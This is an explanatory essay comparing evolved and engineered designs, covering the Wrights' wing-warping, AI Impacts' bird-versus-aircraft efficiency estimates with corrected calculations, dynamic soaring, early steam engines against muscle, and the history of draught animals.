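Wilbur's letter is the earlier evidence, written nine years before the brothers first went to court over their patent. But he wrote it about ten months after testing the idea on a kite, so it cannot show whether he saw the buzzards twist their wings before he thought of twisting a machine's wings. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899* quotes the brothers' sworn accounts of that summer. They first had the idea of setting the two wings at different angles. Orville suggested using axles and gears, which Wilbur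 thought too heavy. Then, while handling a small cardboard box, Wilbur noticed that he could twist it from end to end although its sides stayed stiff, and that a pair of wings braced the same way could twist too. The brothers do not mention buzzards in this account, but they do say that a book about birds revived their interest in flight.

In the lawsuits over the Wrights' patent, Glenn Curtiss, a rival builder, argued that the brothers had not discovered the principle and could not patent it. Chanute, by then on bad terms with them, said that proposals to twist wings were ancient. An inventor facing these claims has little reason to say he got his idea from watching birds, which anyone can do. But Callander gives no date for Orville's remark, and nothing shows that the lawsuits prompted it.

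Orville was probably right that watching was not enough. Ornithologists had watched birds for generations and, according to *Inkling of Idea*, still disagreed about whether they steered with their wings or by shifting their weight. According to the same account, Wilbur saw a pigeon dart about too quickly for weight-shifting to explain it. If so, watching birds gave him a reason to distrust that method, but it could not show him how to build a wing that was stiff enough to carry a man and still able to twist. The brothers solved that problem with the cardboard box and a system of struts and wires that Chanute had borrowed from railway bridges.

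In the first trials of 1900, twisting the wings worked much better than moving the pilot. It also made the gliders slew and slide sideways, which the Wrights had not foreseen. They added fixed fins at the rear, then a movable rudder linked to the wing controls. They did not let the pilot work the two separately until 1905.

The brothers continued to compare their machine with birds after they had flown. In January 1905, in another *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur tried to calculate whether a crow flies on less power than their machine. He assumed that a gliding crow sinks one foot for every eight it travels, so if it moves 12 feet with each wingbeat, each beat must make up for 18 inches of sinking. He reasoned that a crow whose wingtips rose and fell by less than about 22 inches must be flying more efficiently than any machine yet built. He did not know how far the wingtips moved,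 and he said that proof of birds' superiority would make the brothers revise their views. Orville later wrote, in a letter in the Shapell collection, that a buzzard glides at no better an angle than an aeroplane.

### Principle and implementation

Clément Ader, a French electrical engineer, copied an animal's outward form more closely, giving his steam-powered Éole the wings of a bat. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, it left the ground in October 1890 and travelled 185 feet at a height of about eight inches, with no stability. The Éole used a propeller instead of flapping its wings, so Ader too had dropped the animal's motion. He kept the bat's anatomy without finding out how a bat stays balanced.

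Hiram Maxim's machine of 1894 resembled no animal, yet it failed in much the same way as the bat-shaped machine, which suggests that copying a bat was not the main problem. Maxim's machine weighed four tons and had two steam engines of 180 horsepower each. It lifted a few inches off its track, broke through a guard rail and crashed. Both men had enough power to get off the ground but no adequate way to control their machines once they had left it.

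"Copying" a bird can mean copying a principle or copying an implementation. A principle is a relation of cause and effect that holds for any flier, whatever its materials. For example, if one wing meets the air at a steeper angle than the other, it normally lifts more and the flier rolls. An implementation is the particular shape, motion and material that put a principle to use. Animals already have several implementations of flight. In a 1909 deposition, reprinted in the Smithsonian's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur Wright said that he and his brother had come to believe people could fly partly because creatures with "the most dissimilar body structures" could. This variety is better evidence for human flight than a single species would be, because it suggests that no one anatomy is essential.

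| Task | Bird | Wright Flyer, 1903 | What the Flyer shares with the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Curved wing moving through the air | Curved cloth wing moving through the air | Principle, and roughly the shape in cross-section |
| Thrust | Outer wing beats up and down | Propeller turns | Principle |
| Sideways balance | Muscles twist the wingtips | Wires twist the wings | Principle and motion |
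| Stiffness | Hollow bones and quills | Wooden frame braced with wire | Very little |
| Power | Muscle | Petrol engine | Very little |

Twisting the wings was the one motion that the Wrights shared with birds, and later builders replaced it. The French experimenter Robert Esnault-Pelterie, who tried to copy the Wrights' glider in 1904, feared that twisting would weaken the wings, so he left them rigid and added small movable surfaces, soon known as ailerons. His machine flew badly, but other builders adopted ailerons, which Callander notes have the same effect as twisting the whole wing. The wings did not have to twist, but a pilot who had to keep an aeroplane level in gusty air still needed some way to make one wing lift more than the other.

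Inventors stopped imitating the way a bird flaps, but they kept the principles by which its wings lift, propel and balance it. Anyone who claims that a machine succeeded "without copying" an animal has to specify whether they mean the principle or the implementation. For the aeroplane, the claim is true only of the implementation, and even there, inventors copied the curve of the wing.

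## Aeroplanes and birds compared by measurement

Birds and aeroplanes obey the same equations for lift and drag, so one scale can measure both. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (December 2020) examined which fly more efficiently, as a guide to how artificial minds might compare with evolved ones. It concluded that natural designs were more efficient. In October 2022 the group added one solar-powered aircraft, which reversed the result on one of its two measures. Both results depend on energy that the figures leave out.

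### Two animals and ten machines

AI Impacts chose its cases informally. It began with the Boeing 747-400 airliner and two animals known for flying long distances with very different bodies, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. The three scored surprisingly close together, so the group looked for machines that use especially little fuel. It added a paramotor (a paraglider whose pilot wears a propeller), the pedal-powered Gossamer Albatross and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol. It also included several other aeroplanes "for reasons that are now obscure". It wanted to include very small drones but found no data on them.

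The group used two measures. The first, distance per energy, is how far a flier gets on a given amount of energy. The second, mass × distance per energy, multiplies that distance by the total mass kept in the air, including the flier's own.

| Flier | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
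| Gossamer Albatross | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr (added in 2022) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

A monarch butterfly travels at least 100 kilometres on one kilojoule, the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry. An albatross travels 240 metres on the same energy, and a 747 about two millimetres. But the 747 weighs at least 300 million times as much as the butterfly. Drag in level flight is the flier's weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, so a very light flier travels farther per unit of energy almost regardless of its design. This measure would suit someone who wants to send a one-gram sensor across a continent, but it is of little use for comparing ways to carry people.

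Mass × distance per energy removes most of this advantage. In 2020 the albatross scored two to eight times as high as the 747, then the best machine on this measure. *Flights of wonder*, by the editor of the pages, summed up the comparison as "Evolution mostly won." AI Impacts then added the Zephyr, a solar-powered drone, because it "stands out as a very efficient plane". The Zephyr scored about 50 times as high as the albatross, which put engineers ahead on this measure. The monarch stayed ahead on distance per energy, but its lead over the best machine shrank from several thousand times to about 200.

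### Checking the scores

A simple calculation shows whether such scores are possible. UBC's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, from the University of British Columbia, starts with an aircraft whose lift-to-drag ratio is 20. To keep it level, the engine does work equal to one-twentieth of the aircraft's weight times the distance. Dividing that work by the engine's efficiency gives the energy consumed, so

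weight × distance ÷ energy = lift-to-drag ratio × efficiency

The left-hand side is the inverse of the cost of transport, so higher is better. Multiplying AI Impacts' scores by g, or 9.8, converts mass into weight and gives this quantity. Because efficiency cannot exceed 1, a result higher than the flier's lift-to-drag ratio means that the calculation leaves out some of the energy.

The 747 passes the test. *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (Fernandez, 2020) uses a fuel consumption of 10.77 kilograms per kilometre and a range of weights from empty to maximum take-off weight. The middle score of 0.61 becomes 6 when multiplied by 9.8. UBC's *Air Transport* gives the 747 a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 and an engine efficiency of one-third, whose product is 5.7. The same page's operating figure for the larger Airbus A380 works out at 6.1.

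The Gossamer Albatross also passes, with a score of about 3. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of MacCready Gossamer Albatross*, estimated that the pilot produced 200 to 318 watts while crossing the English Channel, with muscles about 18 to 26 per cent efficient. These figures imply a lift-to-drag ratio of about 11 to 17, which is plausible for an aircraft with such long wings.

The living albatross fails. Its middle score of 2.2 becomes 22, but Sachs, Traugott and colleagues (2012), in *Flying at No Mechanical Energy Cost*, put its maximum lift-to-drag ratio at 20. Its muscles would have to be more than 100 per cent efficient. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, divided the bird's average speed over the sea, 12 metres per second, by the 50 watts that its whole body uses in flight. According to Sachs and colleagues, an 8.5-kilogram albatross flying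 at 70 kilometres an hour (19.4 metres per second) in still air would need

8.5 × 9.8 ÷ 20 × 19.4 ≈ 81 watts

of mechanical power alone. The wind supplies what the muscles do not. If the bird had to flap all the way with muscles 25 per cent efficient, about as efficient as a walking human's, it would score 20 × 0.25, or 5. That is slightly below the 747.

Wind also raises the monarch's score. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) assumes that the butterfly soars 50 to 85 per cent of the time, and that soaring uses little more energy than resting. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99* cites estimates that flapping uses 24 to 31 times as much energy as gliding. AI Impacts' rough figure for slow powered flight is 143 metres per joule, which gives a 0.6-gram butterfly a score of about 0.8, roughly a seventh of the airliner's.

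The Zephyr's score becomes about 1,100. An aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio that high could stop its motors at 18 kilometres and glide for about 20,000, halfway round the Earth. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) got this result by dividing the length of an entire flight, 56,000 kilometres, by the energy in one full battery:

24 kg × 435 watt-hours per kg ≈ 10,400 watt-hours ≈ 37.6 megajoules

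But the Zephyr recharges its battery from sunlight every day. AI Impacts also thought that the flight had lasted 26 days. Its source, U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022), gives 64 days and mentions 26 only as the previous record. If the aircraft emptied its battery every night, the battery delivered 64 × 37.6, or about 2,400 megajoules. For an aircraft of 75 kilograms, the score is then

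75 × 56,000,000 ÷ 2,400,000,000 ≈ 1.75 kg·m/J

which becomes 17 when multiplied by 9.8. This still leaves out the solar power that drives the motors directly during the day. If they use as much energy by day as by night, the result is about 9.

AI Impacts stated that it left out energy gained from air currents and sunlight. That rule could justify counting only the charge the Zephyr took off with, but it makes the comparison uneven, because the albatross's score counts all the food energy it uses, including energy from prey it catches on the way. The Zephyr's score also rises with each extra day in the air, although the aircraft becomes no more efficient.

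With the correction, the Zephyr covers at most about 23 metres per kilojoule, less than the 32 of the Spirit of Butts' Farm. On mass × distance per energy, the airliner, the Zephyr and an albatross without wind have fairly similar scores. The 2020 version noted that scores on this measure fell in a narrow band, and suggested that further effort would not easily raise them much. The 2022 version omits that passage, but the corrected figures support it. A flier that has to supply its own energy can score highly only with a high lift-to-drag ratio or high efficiency, and birds and airliners have similar values for both. *Air Transport* calculates a range of 11,400 kilometres for a 747 and notes that the longest non-stop flight by a bird is about the same, for the same reasons.

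### How an albatross gets energy from wind

The albatross's technique is called dynamic soaring. Wind blows more slowly just above the sea than it does 10 or 15 metres higher, and the bird gains energy by moving between the slow air and the fast air. Suppose that the air at the surface is still and the wind higher up blows at 8 metres per second:

1. The bird flies towards the wind at 15 metres per second and climbs into it. Its speed over the sea is still 15, but its speed through the air is now 23.
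2. It turns until the wind is behind it, keeping its speed of 23 through the air. The wind carries it along, so its speed over the sea is now 31.
3. It descends into the still air, where its speed through the air is also 31.
4. It turns back towards the wind and climbs again.

One circuit adds 16 metres per second to the bird's speed, twice the speed of the wind. The example leaves out drag, which uses up the gain. It also leaves out the speed the bird loses in climbing and recovers in descending.

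Sachs and colleagues attached GPS loggers to twenty wandering albatrosses on the Kerguelen islands in the southern Indian Ocean and reconstructed their paths to within half a metre. A typical circuit lasted about 15 seconds and reached a height of about 15 metres, while the bird's speed varied between 10 and nearly 30 metres per second. In the circuit they describe most fully, the bird's combined potential and kinetic energy rose by about 360 per cent, mostly in the upper turn. The bird lost energy in the lower turn, but less than it gained in the upper one, because the wind there was weak. A steady wind with the same speed at every height would not help because, as *Optimal dynamic soaring trades off energy harvest and directional flight* explains, a bird in such a wind has to flap or sink, as it would in still air.

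Machines can do this too when a person steers. ZME Science reports that in 2017 the pilot Spencer Lisenby flew a model glider at 519 miles an hour by dynamic soaring, without an engine. Dynamic soaring is much harder for a drone flying itself, because it has to work out how the wind changes with height from measurements taken only along its own path. In *Towards Robust Optimization-Based Autonomous Dynamic Soaring with a Fixed-Wing UAV*, Harms, Lim and colleagues (2025) wrote that, to their knowledge, no drone had yet kept itself up this way, although several had soared in thermals (columns of rising warm air). They built a system that estimates how the wind changes with height, chooses a path that would gain energy even if the estimate were somewhat wrong, and steers the drone along it. In flight tests in Switzerland the system estimated the wind and followed its path, but it achieved dynamic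 soaring only in simulation.

Several groups were working in 2025 and 2026 on drones that draw energy from the wind. *Next generation of autonomous drones will harness wind like an albatross* (Miller, 2025) describes a University of Cincinnati project funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Its leader, Sameh Eisa, says that albatrosses sense the wind's speed and direction through their nostrils, and that in his simulations computers could not choose a better course in real time. *Индийцы создают дрон, который сможет летать месяцами, питаясь энергией ветра* (Dexter, 2026) reports that an Indian drone meant to fly for months on wind energy exceeded 100 kilometres an hour in tests. *Program Albatross z DARPA ma wydłużyć lot dronów nawet 2 razy* (Benchmark.pl, 2026) covers trials in New Mexico of software that uses air currents to make small drones' flights up to twice as long.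 Lisenby's glider shows that a rigid wing is good enough for dynamic soaring, but drones have lacked the albatross's ability to sense the wind and respond to it.

### Speed, load, height and endurance

Aeroplanes are much faster than birds. Sachs and colleagues cite albatrosses that averaged more than 127 kilometres an hour for over eight hours, helped by strong winds, while airliners cruise at about 900. The difference in load is even greater. According to Life Itself's *Planes*, a 747-400 can carry 416 passengers 14,200 kilometres on 240,000 litres of fuel, and no living bird could lift even one of them. The Zephyr also flies higher than any known bird, and climbed above 60,000 feet on its 64-day flight.

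Birds hold the record for endurance. Outside the breeding season, common swifts spend up to ten months in the air, feeding as they fly, according to *Wind-assisted sprint migration in northern swifts*. Frigatebirds, which also save energy by soaring and gliding, can stay up for several months, according to *Actogram analysis of free-flying migratory birds* (Bäckman, Andersson and colleagues, 2017). The longest flight by a machine lasted 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes and ended on 28 April 2025, according to *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight*, published by AALTO, the Airbus subsidiary that builds the Zephyr. The swift's ten months are more than four times as long. The record flight ended when AALTO had to ditch the aircraft in the Indian Ocean, the second prototype it had lost in three years. Aerospace America reported that the company had not yet reached its target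 of 200 days. In October 2026, *Aertec to design ‘brain’ of solar-powered Zephyr aircraft* (Triguero, 2026) still gave the Zephyr's endurance as 67 days.

### Hovering, landing and gusts

A machine can hover, but it uses a lot of power. To stay up without moving forward, it has to push air downwards continuously, and the least power this can take is

power = weight^1.5 ÷ √(2 × air density × area swept by the propellers)

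A one-kilogram drone with four propellers, each 18 centimetres across, needs at least 61 watts to hover. A winged drone of the same weight with a lift-to-drag ratio of 10 needs only about 12 watts to fly at 12 metres per second, before motor losses. Nanowerk (2026) describes this trade-off. Propeller drones hover and manoeuvre well but use much energy, while fixed-wing aircraft are efficient but cannot hang in the air like a hunting kestrel. Researchers in Tübingen and Stuttgart built a robot called Floaty to avoid the trade-off. It changes its shape to control how the wind holds it up and does not rely on thrust from motors, but like the albatross, it needs suitable wind.

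Perching is difficult for a related reason. A bird landing on a branch tilts its spread wings steeply, so that drag stops it within a short distance, and grips the branch before it can fall. An aeroplane that tilted its wings that far would stall and drop, so it keeps up its flying speed until its wheels touch the ground and then needs a runway to slow down.

Some recent robots flap to gain abilities that ordinary aeroplanes lack. sUAS News' *A flapping robot swims and flies like a diving bird* (2026) describes a machine from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It weighs less than 300 grams and can swim under water, flap out of it and fly on, as about 100 species of bird can. The engineers tested wings and tails of different sizes in a tank and a lake to find combinations that worked. Flapping does not guarantee a bird's endurance. The Eagle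 X, a remote-controlled bird with a wingspan of 1.6 metres, can loop and glide but flies for only 15 minutes, according to Coxworth's *Remote-control eagle flies by flapping its wings and soaring* (2026).

Gusts are a particular danger to machines built for endurance or low power, because such machines have large, light wings. The Gossamer Albatross needed about 300 watts in still air, close to the most its pilot could keep up, and even mild turbulence raised the requirement quickly. The Zephyr avoids most weather by flying above it. The Skydweller, a solar-powered drone which flies lower, crashed into the Gulf of Mexico after 192 hours in the air and an encounter with a storm (Werner, 2026, *Heroic Final Flight Of The Skydweller Drone Lasted Eight Days*). An albatross can lock its wings open to save muscular effort and unlock them when a gust arrives. Airbus' *The albatross is inspiring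 tomorrows aircraft wings* (2019) describes a test aircraft that borrows this idea. Its hinged wing-tips, up to a third of the wing's length, can flap freely.

### Why small machines do badly

Air behaves differently around a small, slow wing. Engineers describe the difference with the Reynolds number, which compares the momentum of the moving air with its viscosity, or stickiness:

Reynolds number = speed × width of the wing from front to back ÷ kinematic viscosity

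A wing's Reynolds number is its speed times its width, divided by the kinematic viscosity of the air, which is about 0.000015 square metres per second near the ground. The Wrights' 1903 Flyer, with wings about 2 metres wide and a speed of 13.7 metres per second, had a Reynolds number of about 1.8 million. A monarch butterfly cruising at 5 metres per second on wings about 3 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 10,000. In smooth flow, friction relative to the other forces on a wing is inversely proportional to the square root of the Reynolds number, so it is about 13 times as important for the butterfly. Slow air also separates more easily from the top of a wing, which reduces lift.

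Insects face this problem too, so it cannot explain why small machines do worse than small animals. Energy storage explains more of the difference. *Air Transport* uses a quantity that the physicist David MacKay called fuel distance, the energy in a kilogram of fuel divided by g. It equals the height to which the fuel could lift its own weight if gravity stayed constant. A flier's approximate range is the fuel distance multiplied by the fuel's share of the flier's mass, the lift-to-drag ratio and the efficiency.

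| Energy store | Energy per kilogram | Fuel distance |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation fuel | 45 MJ | 4,600 km |
| Fat | about 39 MJ | about 4,000 km |
| Zephyr's battery | 1.6 MJ | 160 km |

A monarch may start its migration with 140 milligrams of fat, almost a quarter of its mass. By AI Impacts' figures for slow powered flight, that would take it about 780 kilometres without help from the wind. A drone with the same weight and performance, carrying the Zephyr's kind of battery instead of fat, would fly about 31 kilometres. Even with a motor three times as efficient as the butterfly's muscles, it would fly less than 100. Large aircraft burn fuel instead, but a butterfly-sized engine would lose too much heat through its walls because its surface would be so large relative to its volume.

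Electric motors also get worse as they shrink. With the same magnets and the same current through each square millimetre of wire, a motor half as long, wide and thick produces half as much torque per kilogram, but its wires give off just as much heat per kilogram. To deliver the same power per kilogram, it has to spin twice as fast, and it then needs gears to slow this to a useful wingbeat. Friction in the gears and bearings wastes more of the energy. A smaller muscle, by contrast, produces more force per kilogram, because its force depends on its cross-section, which by the square-cube law shrinks more slowly than its weight.

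In *Undulating flight saves Monarchs energy, says award-winning study with drone implications*, from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, the researcher Sridhar says that even state-of-the-art drones cannot match the monarch's migration of up to 3,000 kilometres. That is not true of all drones, since the Zephyr has flown many times as far and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane, crossed an ocean. But both are much larger than a monarch. The Zephyr has a wingspan of 25 metres, and the Spirit of Butts' Farm was big enough to carry a petrol engine.

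## Steam engines, elephants and muscle

The first steam engines could not have lifted their own weight, but this didn't matter because they stood in buildings above mines and pumped out water, a job previously done by people, animals, windmills and waterwheels. An early engine lost more than 99 per cent of the energy in its coal, whereas a working muscle loses about three-quarters of the energy in its fuel. Engines took over the pumping anyway, because they could be far more powerful than any animal, burned coal, which no animal can eat, and worked all night.

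### From Newcomen to Watt

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first practical piston engine in 1712. The piston hung from one end of a rocking beam, and the rod of a water pump hung from the other. The engine repeated four steps:

1. Steam at little more than atmospheric pressure filled the cylinder, and the piston rose.
2. A jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder and turned the steam back into water, which left a partial vacuum.
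3. The atmosphere pushed the piston down into the vacuum, and the other end of the beam lifted the pump rod with its load of water.
4. The water in the cylinder drained away and fresh steam entered.

In *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam*, Carr (2011) calculated the engine's power from a description written at the time. The engine made 12 strokes a minute, and each stroke lifted 10 gallons of water 153 feet, which is 4.6 horsepower.

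The engine's efficiency also depends on how much coal it burned. John Smeaton, whose constant for air pressure later misled the Wrights, compared engines by the weight of water they could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. Fifteen Newcomen engines averaged 5.59 million pounds. A bushel weighed 84 pounds and held about 702 million foot-pounds of energy, so the efficiency was

5.59 ÷ 702 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

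| Engine | Foot-pounds per bushel of coal | Efficiency | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines, average of fifteen | 5.59 million | 0.8% | 4.6 hp (the first, 1712) |
| Smeaton's engine at Long Benton, 1774 | 9.45 million | 1.35% | 42.2 hp (at the piston) |
| Watt's engine at Wheal Butson, 1792 | 33.0 million | 4.7% | 23.5 hp |

Smeaton improved Newcomen's design by studying the size of the cylinder, the length of the stroke and the pressure. He also had better machining and tighter seals. But he kept the main source of waste, a jet of water that cooled the cylinder on every stroke, so much of the next steam condensed as it reheated the cylinder. This repeated heating and cooling also strained the metal, according to Michigan State University's account of the engine.

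James Watt noticed the waste while repairing a model of a Newcomen engine in Glasgow. In 1765 he designed an engine that condensed its steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. According to *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*, Smeaton tested two of Watt's engines around 1778 and found that they did roughly twice as much work per bushel as his own. By 1792 the engine at Wheal Butson did three and a half times as much.

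Watt's engine used less fuel than Newcomen's but did not replace it everywhere. Watt sold many engines to metal mines in Cornwall, which had to bring in coal from other regions, and his firm charged them a share of the money they saved on fuel. Coal mines could burn nearly worthless waste coal, so many kept their Newcomen engines. One such engine near Bristol, built by 1760, survived until 1900.

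### Why muscle cannot be a heat engine

Newcomen's engine needed cold water as well as fire, because steam that stays hot leaves no vacuum. Every heat engine has a similar need. It takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and gives up the rest at a lower temperature. The largest share it can turn into work, the Carnot limit, depends only on the two temperatures, measured in kelvins from absolute zero:

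limit = 1 − T_cold ÷ T_hot

Steam at atmospheric pressure is at 373 K. With a condenser at 313 K (40°C), the limit is 1 − 313 ÷ 373, or about 16 per cent. Watt's 4.7 per cent was less than a third of this, although his figure also includes heat lost up the chimney and friction in the pump. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, concluded in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy* (1852) that whenever heat flows from a hotter body to a colder one without driving a perfect engine, people lose work they could have had. This happens when steam condenses on a cold cylinder wall.

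A human body at 310 K in air at 293 K has very little temperature difference to use:

1 − 293 ÷ 310 ≈ 0.055

Even a perfect heat engine working between body temperature and air at 293 K (20°C) could turn only about 5 per cent of the heat into work, and on a day as hot as the body it could do no work at all. Muscle reaches roughly 25 per cent. To match that, a heat engine releasing its waste heat into the same air would need a hot part at 293 ÷ 0.75, or about 391 K (118°C), which is hot enough to cook the muscle.

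Muscle avoids the limit because it does not turn its fuel into heat first. It runs on a molecule called ATP, which cells make using energy from food. Splitting ATP directly powers a cycle in which molecules of a protein called myosin attach to filaments of another protein, actin, pull them along and let go. *Cardiac muscle regulatory units are predicted to interact stronger than neighboring cross-bridges*, a study of heart muscle, cites measurements in which this cycle turned 60 to 70 per cent of the available energy into work.

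A whole muscle is less efficient, partly because it also uses energy to switch on and off. To relax, it pumps calcium back into storage. *Metabolic Cost of Activation and Mechanical Efficiency of Mouse Soleus Muscle* reports how much oxygen bundles of mouse muscle still used after researchers blocked their myosin with a drug. Switching on and off accounted for 37 per cent of the energy used in contractions that shortened the muscle. If the remaining 63 per cent went to myosin with an efficiency of 65 per cent, the muscle would turn about 41 per cent of its energy into work. Cells also lose energy when they make ATP from food, which lowers the overall efficiency further.

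### What Kelvin concluded

Without knowing about myosin, Kelvin concluded in 1852 that the body was probably not a heat engine. In a paper whose title begins *On the Mechanical action of Radiant Heat or Light*, he denied that animals have an inherent power to produce mechanical work. Their energy comes from the oxidation of their food. He estimated that a man pumping for six hours a day might turn as much as a quarter of that energy into work. Based on Carnot's principle, he thought it "nearly certain" that the body does not turn the energy into heat first. He guessed that the chemical forces act through electricity, but wrote that only further experiments could settle the matter.

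Kelvin was right about heat, but he also thought the will directs the particles of the body, and he made much more of this later in life. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplements, quotes him as writing that life's influence on matter is "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". The supplement compares people who think machines can never be intelligent to Kelvin, who could not imagine how a body works and so took it to be mystical.

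The comparison is fair to his remark about life, but the supplement's quotation joins that remark to his statement that the body is not a thermodynamic engine, as if they were one mistake. The statement about engines was a sound deduction from temperatures and measured work. It implied that nobody could copy a muscle by building a small steam engine that ran at body temperature. It did not imply that muscle was beyond chemistry, or that engines could not do a horse's work, which they had been doing for more than a century. It also did not make muscle's efficiency an upper limit for engines, because a hotter fire raises the Carnot limit. The engines of a 747 reach an efficiency of about one-third.

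### Horses, elephants and horsepower

Watt needed to tell customers how many horses an engine would replace. According to The Chronicle of the Horse, an American magazine, he supposed that a horse turning a mill pushed with a force of 180 pounds, calculated that it did 32,572 foot-pounds of work a minute, and rounded this up to 33,000. His figures imply a walking speed of about two miles an hour. The rounded figure equals 550 foot-pounds a second, which The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series, converts to about 746 watts.

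Tillers International (2025), an organisation that teaches farming with oxen, considers Watt's figure for horsepower arbitrarily inflated. The engineer Rennie rated an average draught horse at about 500 watts, a little over two-thirds of Watt's figure. The high figure benefited Watt's customers, because a ten-horsepower engine did the work of about fifteen ordinary horses.

Power is different from strength. As Tillers International points out, a team that strains at a load without moving it delivers no power. In one old circus test, a 12,000-pound elephant pulled 8,750 pounds against a spring, or 0.73 pounds per pound of body weight, compared with 1.17 for horses. The square-cube law predicts such a difference. But nothing moved far in the test, so it doesn't show how much work either animal could do in a day.

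Two theses from a veterinary college in Kerala, India, come closer. *Draught Efficiency of Elephants in Timber Mills* (2001) describes six working elephants with an average mass of 4,628 kilograms. They hauled logs at 0.7 metres per second and developed 7.1 horsepower on average, or about 5,300 watts. An elephant could briefly haul 188 per cent of its weight, but only 38 per cent in continuous work.

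The other thesis, *Draught efficiency of asian elephants (Elephas maximus indicus)* (1996), tested how long elephants could keep going. With a pull equal to 10 per cent of their body weight, six elephants worked for three hours without distress. At 20 per cent they showed distress after three hours, and at 30 per cent after two. If an elephant of 4,628 kilograms pulled a tenth of its weight at the speed measured in the timber mills, it would deliver

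0.10 × 4,628 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 3,200 watts

or 4.3 horsepower. *Energy Value of Elephant Labour* estimates that a working elephant uses about 13,000 kilocalories an hour, which is about 15,100 watts. The sustained figure then implies an efficiency of 21 per cent, which is normal for muscle. The 7.1 horsepower from the timber mills would imply 35 per cent, so elephants probably reach it only in short bursts.

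| Worker | Approximate sustained power |
|---|---|
| Labourer, over a working day | 75 watts |
| Average draught horse | 500 watts |
| Elephant, for three hours | 3,200 watts |
| Newcomen's engine of 1712 | 3,400 watts |
| Watt's engine at Wheal Butson, 1792 | 17,500 watts |
| Smeaton's engine at Long Benton, 1774 | 31,500 watts |

The first Newcomen engine was therefore only about as powerful as one elephant, but it could run without stopping. In the timber mills, each elephant did an average of 3,375 kilojoules of hauling a day, equivalent to less than 11 minutes at the power it developed while pulling. Newcomen's engine could do as much in about 16 minutes. To match Watt's engine at Wheal Butson around the clock, a mine owner would have needed about 35 average horses at a time, or 105 in total if each worked eight hours a day.

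Animals also lose much of their advantage in efficiency when it is measured over a whole day, because they eat whether or not they are working. Each elephant in the timber mills ate about 213 kilograms of fodder a day and did about 5.4 megajoules of work hauling, carrying and stacking. If four-fifths of the fodder was water and each kilogram of the rest held 18 megajoules, the elephant turned about 0.7 per cent of the energy in its food into work, slightly less than an early Newcomen engine. Six hours of steady pulling at 3,200 watts would raise this to about 9 per cent. A mine pump runs all the time, which suits an engine, whereas much of the work in a timber yard comes in short bursts.

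### What an engine could not do for itself

An engine needed an industry to build and supply it. In 1690 the French physicist Denis Papin moved a piston by boiling and condensing water, but he struggled to find a workshop that could easily make large tubes. Watt's engines rarely used steam at more than 7 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, because boilers burst and seals leaked. Miners had to dig the coal, and someone had to bring it to the boiler. Watt's engine also needed cold water for its condenser, mechanics to mend it and an operator to start it by working the valves for the first two strokes.

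Early engines were also heavy. The moving parts of Smeaton's engine at Long Benton weighed 8½ tons, so it delivered only about 3.6 watts per kilogram, even without counting the boiler. The Wrights' aeroplane engine delivered about thirty times as much per kilogram. An engine as heavy as Smeaton's had to stay in one place. Later steam engines ran at higher pressures and became light enough to pull trains, but locomotives still needed rails.

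### How long the animals kept their jobs

Railways destroyed some jobs for horses within a few years. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one did by 1833, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on horses and the future of human work. But trains could not stop at every door, and they brought so many goods and passengers to the stations that more horses were needed to carry them the last few miles. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

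Steam engines did horse breeders little harm for most of the age of steam, although DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, writes that the steam engine would make a coal baron rich and a horse breeder poor. The petrol engine ruined the breeders' trade because it was light enough to go wherever a horse could pull a cart or a plough. DeLong quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey's figures, which show that American farms had 26,493,000 horses, mules and other equines in 1915, two centuries after Newcomen's first engine, and 700,000 a hundred years later. Even with petrol engines, the change took decades. In 1940 most American farms with draught animals still had no tractor, and only 5 per cent of all farms had tractors but no horses or mules.

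*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an invented example to explain why horses eventually lost even the jobs that suited them best. A horse can plough one acre a day or move five tons of goods a mile, while a tractor can plough five acres or move fifty tons. The horse's disadvantage is smaller in ploughing, so a farmer with both should have the horse plough an acre, which frees the tractor to move ten more tons. Once moving those ten tons earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse, even though it can still plough. Matthew Lowenstein said in an interview for the Hoover Institution that people who had predicted the end of the horse were right in the long run but wrong about how easy it would be.

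Farmers with less money kept using animals for longer. *Draught Animal Research in India* (Alex and colleagues, 2013) reports that animals' share of the power available to Indian farms fell from 61 to 23 per cent between 1971 and 1991. Yet India had 80.8 million working cattle and buffalo in 1972 and still had 77.7 million in 1992, so the share fell mainly because farmers added engines. By 2007 the number of working animals had fallen to 59 million.

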